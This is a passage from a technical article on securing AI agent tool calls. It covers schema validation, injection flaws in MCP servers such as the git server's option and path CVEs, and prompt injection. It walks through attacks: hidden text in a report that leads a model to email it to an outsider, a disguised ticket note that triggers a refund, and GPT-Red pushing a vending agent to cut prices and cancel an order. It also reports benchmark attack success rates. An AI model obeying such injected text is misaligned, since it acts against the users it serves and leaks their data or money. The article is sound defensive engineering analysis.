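| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.4% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 20.9% |

Dates were the largest problem for every model. A schema can catch a missing argument if the field is required, but it accepts a wrong date in the right format. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the faulty calls would have passed a schema check. They made the benchmark hard on purpose, and the totals fell to between 8% and 12% with a larger share of easy requests. A language model classified the errors, and human reviewers confirmed between 88% and 93% of its verdicts on arguments.

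*Agent Seer* (2026), which describes a system that writes test scenarios for tools, breaks down 360 records with faulty arguments in more detail. The main fault was an inaccurate value in 223 of them and an irrelevant argument in 44. The other 93 had faults of format, type, completeness or naming, which a schema can catch. On these figures, a validator could stop at most about a quarter of the faulty calls.

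Models still make type errors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, many of them small, consistently made both type errors and value errors. The programming language seemed to affect how well one eight-billion-parameter model, CoALM-8B, performed. It was right on 92.5% of the tests with a single Python tool, but on only 60% with Java tools and 54% with JavaScript tools.

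In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), constrained decoding raised the share of well-formed calls from the small model Qwen3-8B by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Two other models already wrote well-formed calls every time, and constrained decoding didn't change their accuracy.

Benchmarks also contain errors, and some of these inflate the reported rate of wrong values. *SPRING-5* (2026) examined 121 requests that two models both failed. In four cases the answer key required a value that the tool's `enum` excluded, and in seven it required a field that the schema didn't declare. The study's first scoring method also marked 15 calls wrong for giving a year as a number, which the schema required, because the answer key had it as text. Correcting this raised the baseline score from 55.1% to 59.1%. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* found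 that the stored answer contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks. The gap between valid and correct calls is too large and too consistent to come only from benchmark errors, but its exact size is uncertain.

### A schema check that improves accuracy

A schema check can also help a model to choose the right tool. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Try, Check and Retry*, developed a method for models that have to choose among many tools:

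1. **Try.** The program divides the tools into small groups, and the model attempts a call with each group separately.
2. **Check.** A validator discards a call if the tool doesn't exist, if the argument names don't match the schema, if a required argument is missing, or if a value has the wrong type.
3. **Retry.** The model sees only the tools whose calls passed, and writes the final call.

The researchers then removed one step at a time. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark, with 20 tools to choose from:

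| Version | Correct calls |
|---|---|
| All three steps | 64.8% |
| Without Check | 52.2% |
| Without Try | 36.8% |
| Without Retry | 5.3% |
| The model alone | 53.5% |

Without the schema check, the method did slightly worse than the model alone, probably because a model that gets only irrelevant tools may still attempt a call. Such calls often don't fit the schema, so the check removes those tools from the final choice.

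The result is less informative about validation as a safeguard, because the check only narrows the choice of tools and the method doesn't repeat it on the final call. The check also covers names and types but not values, so it would accept `docx` as a format. The benefit shrinks as models grow. Averaged over two benchmarks with 20 tools, the whole method added 25.1 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 11.5 for one with 3 billion, and 4.1 for one with 7 billion.

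### Do better models make validation unnecessary?

That trend and the figures from *MCP-Bench* suggest that validation will matter less as models improve. If 99.3% of GPT-5's calls already fit the schema, its successors may not need a validator.

Agents can make many calls in a single task. If each call has a 99.3% chance of fitting the schema, and failures are independent, the chance that all 50 calls in a task fit is 0.993<sup>50</sup>, or about 70%. About 30% of such tasks would contain at least one malformed call.

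Newer models also aren't always better at following tool schemas. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added undeclared fields, such as `requireUnique`, when calling the file-editing tool of Pi, a coding agent. Older Claude models didn't. The rest of the call was usually correct. In one user's long session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed this way. A short, fresh request didn't reproduce the fault, and strict mode removed it.

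Ronacher suspects that training is the cause. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, accepts alternative field names and silently drops unknown fields. A model trained with such a program would succeed despite these mistakes, so training would do little to correct them. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this explanation, but it resembles Thomson and Schinazi's warning that tolerant software makes faults permanent. The OpenAI models that Ronacher tested didn't show the problem.

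Iyer's experiment points the same way. It put 60 requests designed to provoke errors to each of ten models, so its rates are much higher than those in normal use. The models received their tools either through an interface that handled the schemas or as plain text in the prompt:

| Model | Errors through the schema interface | Errors with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 13% |
| Mistral Large 3 (675 billion parameters) | 17% | 55% |
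| Ministral 3 8B | 30% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 55% |

Opus 4.8's zero overstates its reliability, because the model made no call at all in 70% of those trials. Through the schema interface, the larger model in each family made clearly fewer errors, so Iyer's conclusion that larger models are no better holds only for plain text. A change of interface can therefore undo the gain from a more capable model, and a tool's developer often doesn't control which interface the caller uses.

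A tool should reject malformed calls even when they are rare, because the decision weighs one retry against the expected damage from executing one malformed call. That comparison stays the same if a better model writes one malformed call a month instead of a hundred.

Better models weaken the case for rules that sometimes reject safe calls. As models improve, such a rule stops fewer unsafe calls but may block just as many safe ones. For example, a rule against apostrophes would still reject O'Brien's address. A developer with a better model can therefore drop some of these rules and put more work into lookups, since most of the remaining mistakes are values that pass validation but are wrong.

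## Arguments that exploit the code behind a tool

An argument that leads out of the exports folder may be a model's mistake, or an attacker may have chosen it through prompt injection. An attacker can tailor the value to exploit whatever program handles it next. Most tools are thin layers over older software. `export_report` might query a database, run a separate program to make the PDF, and save the result through the file system. Each of these interprets input by its own rules, so a value that was plain data in the JSON can become an instruction.

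### How data becomes an instruction

Suppose the executor makes the PDF by running a converter, and builds the command by joining strings:

```python
command = "make-pdf " + report_id + " " + output_file
run_in_shell(command)
```

A *shell* is a program that interprets typed commands. In a Unix shell, `&` ends one command and starts another. Given the harmless file name `Q3 & Q4 sales.pdf`, the shell runs the converter on `Q3` and then looks for a program called `Q4`, which an attacker would replace with a real command.

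Databases can misread values in the same way. SQL encloses text values in apostrophes. If the executor pastes `o'brien@example.com` into a query, the apostrophe ends the value early, and the database tries to parse the rest of the address as SQL. This address causes an error, but an attacker can write a value in which the text after the apostrophe is valid SQL. In both examples, the developer relied on a boundary made of characters that the value itself may contain.

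| Program that receives the value | What can go wrong | Safer way to pass the value | Useful limit in the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Characters that separate or combine commands | Start the program directly, with a list of arguments | A narrow `pattern` |
| Database | An apostrophe that ends the text early | A parameterised query | An `enum` for column names |
| Code generator | A quotation mark that ends a string early | A library function that escapes the value | A `pattern` for plain names |
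| Option parser | A leading hyphen | A marker that ends the list of options | A `pattern` that excludes a leading hyphen |
| File system | A path that leads out of the folder | Resolve the path, then test it | A file name without slashes |
| Network client | An address inside the company's network | Choose the address from a fixed list | An `enum` of destinations |

A path or network address can exploit a tool while staying in its place in a command. The program reads it as a name, as the developer intended, but the name points to a location the developer didn't expect, which makes this another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

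For example, a new version of `export_report` might upload the file to a web address that the model supplies. The request would come from the company's own server, which can often reach internal systems that outsiders can't. Checking the host name is not enough. In *DNS rebinding*, described in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026), an attacker's domain name first leads to an outside address and later to an internal one. The executor should look up the address once, check it, connect to that same address, and repeat the check after every redirect. If the company uploads to only three places, it is simpler to offer an `enum` of three names and keep the addresses in the executor.

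### Validation, safe construction and sandboxing

Validation rejects a value before the tool runs. *Safe construction* accepts the value but passes it on separately from the instructions. *Sandboxing* limits what the running program can reach.

For a database, safe construction means a parameterised query:

```python
db.execute("SELECT name FROM contacts WHERE email = ?", [recipient])
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The developer fixes the structure of the query and the value can only fill the placeholder, so the apostrophe in O'Brien's address is treated as an ordinary character. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. If the model can choose which column to sort by, the tool also needs an `enum` of column names.

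To run another program safely, the executor can start it without a shell:

```python
run(["make-pdf", report_id, output_file])
```

The converter now receives each item separately, and `&` has no special meaning.

Safe construction is necessary because a schema can't limit every field narrowly. The strict schema for `export_report` accepts apostrophes in `recipient` and any character in `note`, so neither value is safe to paste into a query. The pattern for `report_id` excludes everything that a shell or database could misread, but the executor should still use safe construction for it, because someone may later loosen the pattern to allow a new kind of report number without knowing that a query depends on it.

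Sandboxing is for attacks that get past the other two defenses. He et al. recommend running MCP servers without administrator rights, with access to only their working folder and the network connections the tools need. A sandbox must allow whatever the tool needs for its normal work, so it more often limits the damage from a bad argument than prevents it.

### The flaws in Anthropic's git server

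Starting a program without a shell doesn't protect against *option injection*, in which the program reads a value as an option, a setting that changes what it does. Command-line programs usually treat any item that begins with a hyphen as an option. The strict schema for `export_report` doesn't prevent this, because its pattern for `output_file` allows hyphens anywhere, so `-draft.pdf` passes. That is harmless if the executor saves the file through a library, but `make-pdf` might read the name as an option. The pattern `^[a-z0-9][a-z0-9-]*\.(pdf|csv)$` rejects such names by requiring a letter or digit at the start.

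Anthropic's `mcp-server-git`, the official MCP server for the version control program git, had a flaw of this kind. Its `git_diff` tool compares versions of code and takes a `target`, the name of a branch or commit. Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, published the old code in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*. The server passed `target` to git without checking it. Git has an option that writes the comparison to a file, so a call that supplied this option instead of a branch name could overwrite any file the server had permission to change.

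MITRE, which maintains the CVE catalogue of publicly known software flaws, lists the problem as CVE-2025-68144. According to MITRE's *mcp-server-git argument injection* (2025), the server now rejects values that begin with a hyphen and uses git to check whether a value names a real branch or commit.

The other flaw, CVE-2025-68145, was a missing path check. A user could start the server with a setting that restricted it to one *repository*, a folder of code with its history. But the server never checked each call's `repo_path` argument against that setting, so a call could reach any other repository the server had access to. According to MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), the fix resolves both paths, including any links, and then checks whether the requested path lies inside the permitted one.

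The repaired code appears on *git_diff*, a page in Glama's directory of MCP servers. According to a comment there, `target` needs both checks because somebody could create a branch whose name begins with a hyphen, and that name would pass the lookup. The function provides all the protection. The schema still declares `target` and `repo_path` as plain strings, so a client can't learn the rules by reading it.

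MITRE's records of 17 December 2025 list version 2025.12.17 as the fix, "when it is released". GitHub's advisory of the same name (2025), updated three days later, lists 2025.12.18 for the option flaw, as does GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) for the path flaw. He et al. still recommend 2025.12.17 or later, but it is safer to follow the GitHub and GitLab advisories, which are more recent.

Cyata first reported the unchecked paths in June 2025, but the report did not immediately lead to a fix. Anthropic reopened the case in July, after Cyata reported the option flaw and showed that an attacker could run code by combining the git server with a tool that writes files. Reviewing each tool separately would have missed that combination.

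The December fix didn't cover every field. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists another path flaw in the same server, in the `files` argument of `git_add`, which version 2026.1.14 corrected. An unrelated project, git-mcp-server, also had another flaw reported after a fix. It pasted arguments into shell commands until version 2.1.5, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-53107*. In September 2026 it received a new CVE for option injection, which VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* traces to fields in three tools that had no check for a leading hyphen.

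### Would a strict schema have stopped them?

A schema could have stopped the flaw that let `target` pass an option to git. The rule `"pattern": "^[^-]"` on `target` requires a first character other than a hyphen, so the validator would have rejected the call before git started.

No pattern written in advance could have stopped the path flaw, because the developer doesn't know which repository each user will choose. The server could build its schema at start-up and put the chosen path in a `const`, or drop `repo_path` when the user has named a single repository. But if the user allows a folder of several repositories, the server has to check the file system, because a link inside the folder may point outside it.

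Removing a tool is sometimes the better fix. An earlier version of the server had a `git_init` tool that could create a repository anywhere on the disk. The tool list in Glama's copy no longer includes it.

He and colleagues examine four other flaws in detail, and a tool's schema would have done little about any of them:

- Orval, a code generator, copied text from an API description into the program code it produced.
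- Dive, a desktop application, let a link install a new MCP server without enough confirmation from the user.
- MCP's TypeScript kit shipped without protection against DNS rebinding.
- The same kit had a slow regular expression that an attacker could use to stall a server.

A schema would clearly have stopped one of the six cases. He and colleagues chose the cases to cover different components and causes, so one in six isn't an estimate of how often schemas help.

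### Permitted values and forbidden patterns

The rule `^[^-]` forbids a hyphen as the first character and permits everything else. An option parser identifies options by their leading hyphen, so this rule covers every option, including those that git's developers may add later.

Shells and databases usually have several ways to write the same instruction, using different functions, capitals, comments or encodings. A list of forbidden patterns has to include all of them, and a new version of the database may add more. A list of permitted values doesn't need to cover these variations.

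Omissions from a permitted list are also easier to notice than omissions from a forbidden list. If a developer leaves a valid value out of a permitted list, the tool rejects a good call, the user complains, and the developer adds the value. An omission from a forbidden list lets the tool accept an attack, perhaps without anyone noticing.

The release notes in Glama's *v1.1.0*, for a small MCP server that works with PostgreSQL, describe both a denylist and an allowlist. The server rejects query conditions that contain any of a handful of suspicious patterns, including comment markers and a function that makes the database wait. An attacker can still slow the database without that function, for instance by making it compare two huge tables, and a legitimate search for text that contains two hyphens, which mark a comment in SQL, may fail. The server also restricts the name of a search configuration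 to letters, digits and underscores, up to 63 characters. This rule is much easier to trust because none of the permitted characters can end the name early.

Forbidden patterns are still useful as alarms. He et al. suggest watching the logs for shell characters, `..` in paths and unusually large inputs. A false alarm takes someone a minute to check but doesn't block a user's export.

### How common these flaws are

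He and colleagues searched the CVE catalogue for flaws in MCP software disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. Most of the results were unrelated to the protocol, because "MCP" has other meanings in chip packaging, industrial control and health care.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" | – | 119 |
| Remove duplicates and reserved or rejected entries | 11 | 108 |
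| Remove entries where "MCP" means something else | 72 | 36 |
| Remove entries not tied to a specific MCP component | 8 | 28 |
| Remove incomplete or unconfirmed entries | 4 | 24 |

Of the 24 flaws, 18 involved insufficient input validation. Seven of the 24 were command injection, five were path traversal (paths that lead out of the permitted folder) and four were remote code execution (an attacker can run code on somebody else's machine). He and colleagues attribute all 16 of these at least partly to poor input validation.

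"Input" here covers more than the arguments of a tool call. Only eight of the 16 flaws were in MCP servers, where tool arguments normally arrive. The rest were in clients and software kits, and in some cases, like Orval's, the input came from files that a developer had loaded.

With 24 cases, three of them from `mcp-server-git`, a few flaws can change the percentages noticeably. The dataset also includes only flaws that somebody found and disclosed, so it can't show what share of MCP servers are vulnerable.

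The severity ratings are less reliable than the counts. He and colleagues rate 21 of the 24 flaws as critical or high, and describe both git flaws above as critical. Those two flaws have scores of 6.3 and 6.4 out of 10 in MITRE's records, which is medium. VulnCheck gave 8.7 to the very similar option flaw in git-mcp-server. He and colleagues also present the option flaw in Anthropic's server as shell injection, but MITRE classifies it as argument injection, which removing the shell would not fix.

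Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, looked at the code itself. They ran static analysis, which searches for suspicious patterns in code without running it, on 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python. Each had more than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. The analysis found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%), with 15,962 findings in total:

| Weakness | Share of all findings |
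|---|---|
| Missing authorisation | 30.4% |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 15.9% |
| Missing authentication | 15.3% |
| Improper authentication | 7.4% |
| SQL injection | 6.7% |

Path traversal appeared in 82 of the servers, or 37%.

The two studies differ on which kind of flaw is most common. It is access control in the static analysis and input validation in the CVE dataset, where only four of the 24 flaws involve access control. The methods explain some of the difference. An analysis program can flag every function that lacks a permission check, including those in a server that runs only on its owner's laptop and may not need one, whereas a flaw usually enters the CVE catalogue because somebody has argued that it does harm. Kumar and colleagues also used a language model to draft many of their search rules, tested those rules mainly for whether they ran without errors, and reported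 no false-alarm rate. I would not read 86% as the share of servers that an attacker could exploit.

Even so, the static analysis is a useful correction to the CVE counts. If even a modest share of the access-control findings are real, many servers have weaknesses that no argument schema would fix.

He and colleagues attribute the concentration of well-known flaws to missing security requirements in the MCP specification. That claim is too strong, because the specification already has a rule on validating inputs. Their proposal to require length limits, character restrictions and lists of permitted values would make that rule more specific.

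### Tools that accept a whole language

All these remedies depend on the developer writing the instruction and the model filling in a value. Some tools let the model write the whole instruction, such as `execute_sql`, the example from the Model Context Protocol specification. The developer could turn its `region` argument into an `enum`, but could add little to the string type of `query` except a maximum length. A parameterised query doesn't help either, because the tool is built to run whatever SQL it receives, so there is no fixed query to put a placeholder in.

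The protection then has to come from limits on what the tool can do in the database. The specification's example is for Spanner, a Google Cloud database, and Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists separate tools for reading and changing it. `execute_sql_readonly` can only read data, `execute_sql` can also change it, and `update_database_schema` is required to change the database's structure. A company can give its sales assistant only the read-only tool. The extension described in DuckDB MCP's *Security Guide* similarly disables its tool for changing data by default.

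A tool described as read-only can still allow writes if its code doesn't enforce the restriction properly. According to Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, an article from a software vendor, Datadog Security Labs reported in April 2026 that the official MCP server for PostgreSQL ran each query inside a read-only transaction but didn't check whether the text contained more than one statement. A statement that ended the transaction would therefore lift the restriction on any statements after it. Connecting through a database account without write permission is safer, because the database checks the account's permissions for every statement.

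A developer can also parse the query and permit only certain kinds of statement, much as Sassaman and colleagues proposed. Socket's *SqlAugur* describes a small project that does this for Microsoft's SQL Server, using Microsoft's own parser and running only `SELECT` statements, which read data. The claim that this is safe comes from the project itself, and a `SELECT` can still read payroll data or keep the database busy for an hour. Whichever method the developer uses, the database account should have access only to the tables the assistant needs, and the database should enforce a time limit on queries.

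The strongest option is to stop accepting the language. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) presents a server that places a layer of defined objects, with permissions for each role, between the model and the database. For the sales assistant, a developer could replace `execute_sql` with a tool that finds reports by department and month:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
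    "department": { "enum": ["sales", "finance", "support"] },
    "year":  { "type": "integer", "minimum": 2015, "maximum": 2030 },
    "month": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 12 }
  },
  "required": ["department", "year", "month"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The executor puts these values into a parameterised query that the developer wrote. The schema allows 3 × 16 × 12 = 576 combinations, few enough to test every one.

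The narrower tool can't answer questions nobody planned for, such as which customers bought less this year than last. Analysts who need such answers may have good reason to keep `execute_sql` but run it through a read-only account. The same choice arises for tools that run shell commands or program code, which coding assistants can hardly work without. A schema can't make these tools safe, so the sandbox they run in has to be designed to handle any command.

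## Why a valid call can still be the attacker's

An attacker can use hidden text to make the model call a tool in the ordinary way, but for a purpose the user never intended. This doesn't require exploiting the software behind the tool.

Consider two conversations with the sales assistant. In the first, a user asks it to send the September report to Kim, an outside consultant. In the second, a user asks only for a summary of the report, but Kim has added hidden text to it that tells the model to e-mail her a copy. The model writes the same arguments for `export_report` both times:

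```json
{
  "report_id": "R-004821",
  "output_file": "september-sales.pdf",
  "format": "pdf",
  "recipient": "kim@example.net",
  "note": "Here are the September sales figures."
}
```

### Why no check on the arguments can tell them apart

The validator only checks the arguments against the schema. Both conversations produce the same arguments, so it must accept both calls or reject both. If it accepts them, Kim receives a report that the second user never meant to share, but if it rejects them, the first user can't send the report.

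This argument applies whether the check is a JSON Schema, a hand-written function, or a language model that reads only the arguments. A check that decided at random would accept both calls with the same probability.

A validator can't use statistics about past calls to separate an attacker's call from a user's when the arguments are identical. Suppose the tool receives this exact call 1,000 times, and hidden text caused 10 of them (the numbers are invented). Accepting every call makes 10 errors, and rejecting every call makes 990. No rule based on the arguments alone can average fewer than 10 errors. If a leaked report does far more harm than a blocked export, the company may still prefer to reject them all, but that would in effect ban even honest users from writing to Kim.

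### Would a tighter schema help?

A tighter schema leaves an attacker fewer harmful calls to choose from. If the company only sends reports to its 40 employees, the developer can replace the pattern for `recipient` with an `enum` of their addresses. Kim's address then fails validation, and users can still send reports to any employee. The attacker would need access to an employee's mailbox or have to settle for a smaller harm, such as sending the salary report to a colleague who shouldn't read it.

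But users sometimes need each of the 40 remaining addresses, and an attacker can name any of them in hidden text. The schema can block calls that only an attacker would want, but it can't block calls that a user might also want without blocking them for the user too.

A valid call can still be the attacker's even when the schema allows only one input. A `cancel_subscription` tool might take no arguments, so its schema accepts only an empty object. Every valid call is then identical, whether the user asked to cancel or the model followed instructions in a web page.

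Requiring a field such as `requested_by_user` to be `true` does not show that the user asked for the call, because the model writes that field too, and injected text can tell it what to write. Arcjet, which sells protection for agents, makes the same point about identity in *How to prevent a malicious tool call from hijacking your AI agent*. If a tool checks permissions against a user ID that the model supplied, an injection can supply a different ID, so the ID has to come from the authenticated session.

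### What other controls use

A control can distinguish the two conversations about Kim only if it uses information that differs between them. The table compares schema validation with three other common controls.

| Control | Information it uses | What it decides | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | The arguments and the schema | Whether the call has an acceptable form | Hidden text makes the model send a report to a valid address |
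| Authorisation | The user's identity, the action and the object | Whether this user may do this | The user has the right to export the report but didn't ask to |
| User confirmation | The call on the screen, and the user's own intention | Whether the user wants this call | The user approves the twentieth request of the day without reading it |
| Injection detection | The text that the model reads | Whether the text looks like an attack | The hidden text resembles an ordinary business note |

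Authorisation fails to separate the two conversations for much the same reason as validation. It checks the identity, action and object, so if both users have the right to send the report to Kim, the result is the same each time. It can distinguish between users with different rights, but it can't detect whether a user asked for the action.

In Arcjet's main example, a customer's support ticket about a damaged order contains an instruction to issue a full refund, disguised as a system note. The agent calls `issue_refund` with a valid order number and an amount of $89.99. The call passes both the schema check and the check against the list of permitted tools. Arcjet recommends adding a check inside the tool. Its sample code compares the order's owner with the session's user, and the refund amount with the order's refundable total.

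That check stops a refund on somebody else's order. But the customer in the example wants a refund on their own order, for an amount that the order allows. If the session runs under the customer's identity, the check passes and the refund goes through. If it runs under an employee's identity, the check fails for every customer's order, including those that should be refunded. The sample code also sends refunds above a threshold to a person. In this case, only that rule could stop the attack, and only if the threshold is below $89.99.

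### Why an identifier needs an ownership check

Authorisation is still essential, because a schema can't establish who owns the object an identifier refers to. In the Model Context Protocol specification's example of a handle, the tool `create_basket` returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes it to `add_item`. A schema could require `bsk_` followed by six letters or digits, but every other customer's basket identifier would match that pattern too.

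Hidden text in a product review could include the identifier of a stranger's basket, and the model may then write that identifier in its next call. The specification therefore treats a handle as a name and not as a capability in Hardy's sense, which would also grant access. The server has to look up the basket's owner and check that it is the caller.

The server has to check the user's access to the handle on every call, because the model writes the handle again each time and may write a different one. The user can also lose access between calls. And since the 2026 Model Context Protocol has no sessions, the server can't rely on an earlier check of the connection. Each request carries a client identity, but in the protocol announcement's example this is a program's name and version, which don't identify the person using it.

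On servers that don't identify their users, a handle works as a *bearer token*, which gives access to anyone who presents it. The specification recommends making such handles long, random and short-lived. Randomness prevents guessing, but the model has to read a handle to use it, so an attacker can inject text that instructs the model to copy the handle into an e-mail.

The report numbers in `export_report` are easier to abuse because they are short enough for anyone to guess. An ownership check stops an attacker from using hidden text to obtain reports that the user isn't allowed to read. For reports the user is allowed to read, the company needs some evidence of what the user wanted.

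### Confirmation and detection

Asking the user to confirm a call gives direct evidence of whether the user wants it. The specification recommends that client software ask the user before sensitive operations and show the arguments, partly to prevent data leaks. A user who asked for a summary and sees a request to e-mail the report to Kim has good reason to refuse.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) objects that permission requests cause alert fatigue and assume that the user understands what the action will do. If someone approves 60 exports a day and hidden text causes one in 10,000 of them, they will see a bad request about once in 167 working days, by which time clicking "approve" has become a habit. Arcjet therefore recommends requiring confirmation only for a short list of irreversible actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to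 outsiders.

Detectors look for the attack earlier, in the text that the model reads. A detector could flag Kim's hidden text in the second conversation and find nothing in the first. But legitimate tasks often require the model to take values from documents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes test tasks such as paying a bill stored in a file and inviting a person whose e-mail address is on her website. A forged bill with a different account number contains no instruction to the model, so a detector that looks for instructions would miss it.

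Software can also compare the call with the user's request. If someone asks for a summary and the model tries to send an e-mail, the mismatch is suspicious even if nobody recognises the attack. This check would catch the second conversation about Kim. It wouldn't help if the user had asked for an export and the attacker had changed only the address. Designs that track the source of each value handle that case more directly. If a second model makes the comparison, it may also read the attacker's text and follow it.

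All these checks examine one call at a time, but some calls are harmful only in combination. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and later to publish the project. The file contains a secret key, so publishing the project also publishes the key. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, with no attacker involved. Arcjet calls general reasoning about such sequences an open problem and suggests writing rules for a few known combinations, such as a bulk read of customer data followed by any tool that sends data out.

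### How AgentDojo counts a successful attack

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built, tests agents in four simulated settings: an office, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. A case runs as follows:

1. The benchmark places the attacker's text where a stranger could realistically put it, such as in an e-mail or on a web page.
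2. The agent works on the user's task and reads that text along the way.
3. Ordinary code inspects the environment afterwards. The attack succeeds if the attacker's goal has come true, for example if money has moved to the attacker's account.

The researchers use code instead of a language model to judge the result because the injected text might fool the judge as well.

An attacker who wants to move money needs a call that the tool accepts, because a rejected call changes nothing in the environment. Each attacker goal comes with a sequence of ordinary, well-formed tool calls that achieves it. In the travel setting, a user might ask for the cheapest top-rated hotel in London while the attacker wants the most expensive one in Paris, and both goals end in a normal booking.

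According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives agents the attacker's goals as user requests, to check that the goals are achievable. The same goal is therefore a legitimate request in one test and an attack in another, much like the two conversations about Kim.

AgentDojo doesn't measure how many of these attacks a stricter schema would stop. A bank tool that accepted only the user's saved payees would reject a transfer to the attacker's account, but a similar list for hotels couldn't exclude the Paris hotel without also blocking users who want to stay there.

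Removing tools works better than checking their arguments, but it doesn't stop every attack. In one of the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text, and the rest are removed. This reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack.

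### Prices in a vending machine

In 2026, OpenAI demonstrated an attack of this kind on a live system, a vending machine built by Andon Labs and run by an AI agent in OpenAI's own office. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes the attacker, GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses to prompt injection. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it got the live agent to cut the price of an item to the minimum of $0.50, list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

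This was a company's test of a system on its own premises, and the published account doesn't include the tool calls. But a shop's operator does need to change prices, list items and cancel orders. The $0.50 price was within the permitted range, so a schema that enforced the range's minimum would have accepted it.

The three goals call for different controls. An ownership check could have protected the other customer's order, if the agent had acted with the rights of the customer it was talking to. For the expensive item, the tool could have compared the price with the item's cost, which requires live data. The cheap item is harder to protect, because a shop may have good reasons to sell something at its minimum price.

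### Attack rates for recent models

How often injected text succeeds depends on the model, the attack and the place where the text appears. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo on 13 models. They put the same text either in a tool's output or in its description, and left everything else unchanged. The table shows how often the attacker's goal came true:

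| Model | Text in the tool's output | Text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Average of all 13 models | 37.5% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4 would have appeared immune in a test that used only tool outputs. The right-hand column also shows a gap in strict schemas, because tightening the constraints doesn't change the descriptions. The study used one main kind of attack text, so other attacks might produce a different pattern.

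Withholding tools reduced both rates to zero in a smaller test with three models, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

Attackers can also try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of the 2025 model by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, those rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Attacks therefore seem to succeed within a few attempts in some scenarios and fail many times in others. Attacks on two rival models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, succeeded up to 92% of the time.

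Newer models do better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for attackers who had 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the benchmark to Gray Swan and adds the figure for Opus 4.8:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
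| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The 2025 and 2026 tests may have used different attacks, so the fall from one to the other doesn't measure progress exactly.

Safeguards around the model can further reduce successful attacks. VentureBeat reports that they lowered the success rate of single attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding tasks from 7.03% to 2.09%. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 web browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers don't choose their methods at random.

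Companies' own tests can give much more favourable results. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and Help Net Security reports that the model failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, single attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time, about 60 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

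A company can reasonably choose a model partly for its resistance to prompt injection. But it shouldn't give a tool more authority on the assumption that the attacks the model fails to resist will produce malformed calls.

### What validation still contributes

Validation limits what the attacker can achieve with a successful injection. In the vending machine, a minimum price of $0.50 stops the attacker from giving items away or setting a negative price that might credit money to the buyer. In `export_report`, the strict schema blocks undeclared fields such as `cc` and limits `note` to 500 characters, though a note of that length can still contain a password or a customer's address.

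Limiting what each call can contain doesn't limit how many calls the model makes. An attacker who wants more than 500 characters can have the model send several notes that each pass validation. Arcjet recommends a budget shared by all the calls in a run, because a limit on user requests would count a run with 40 tool calls as one request.

### Are rejections a sign of attack?

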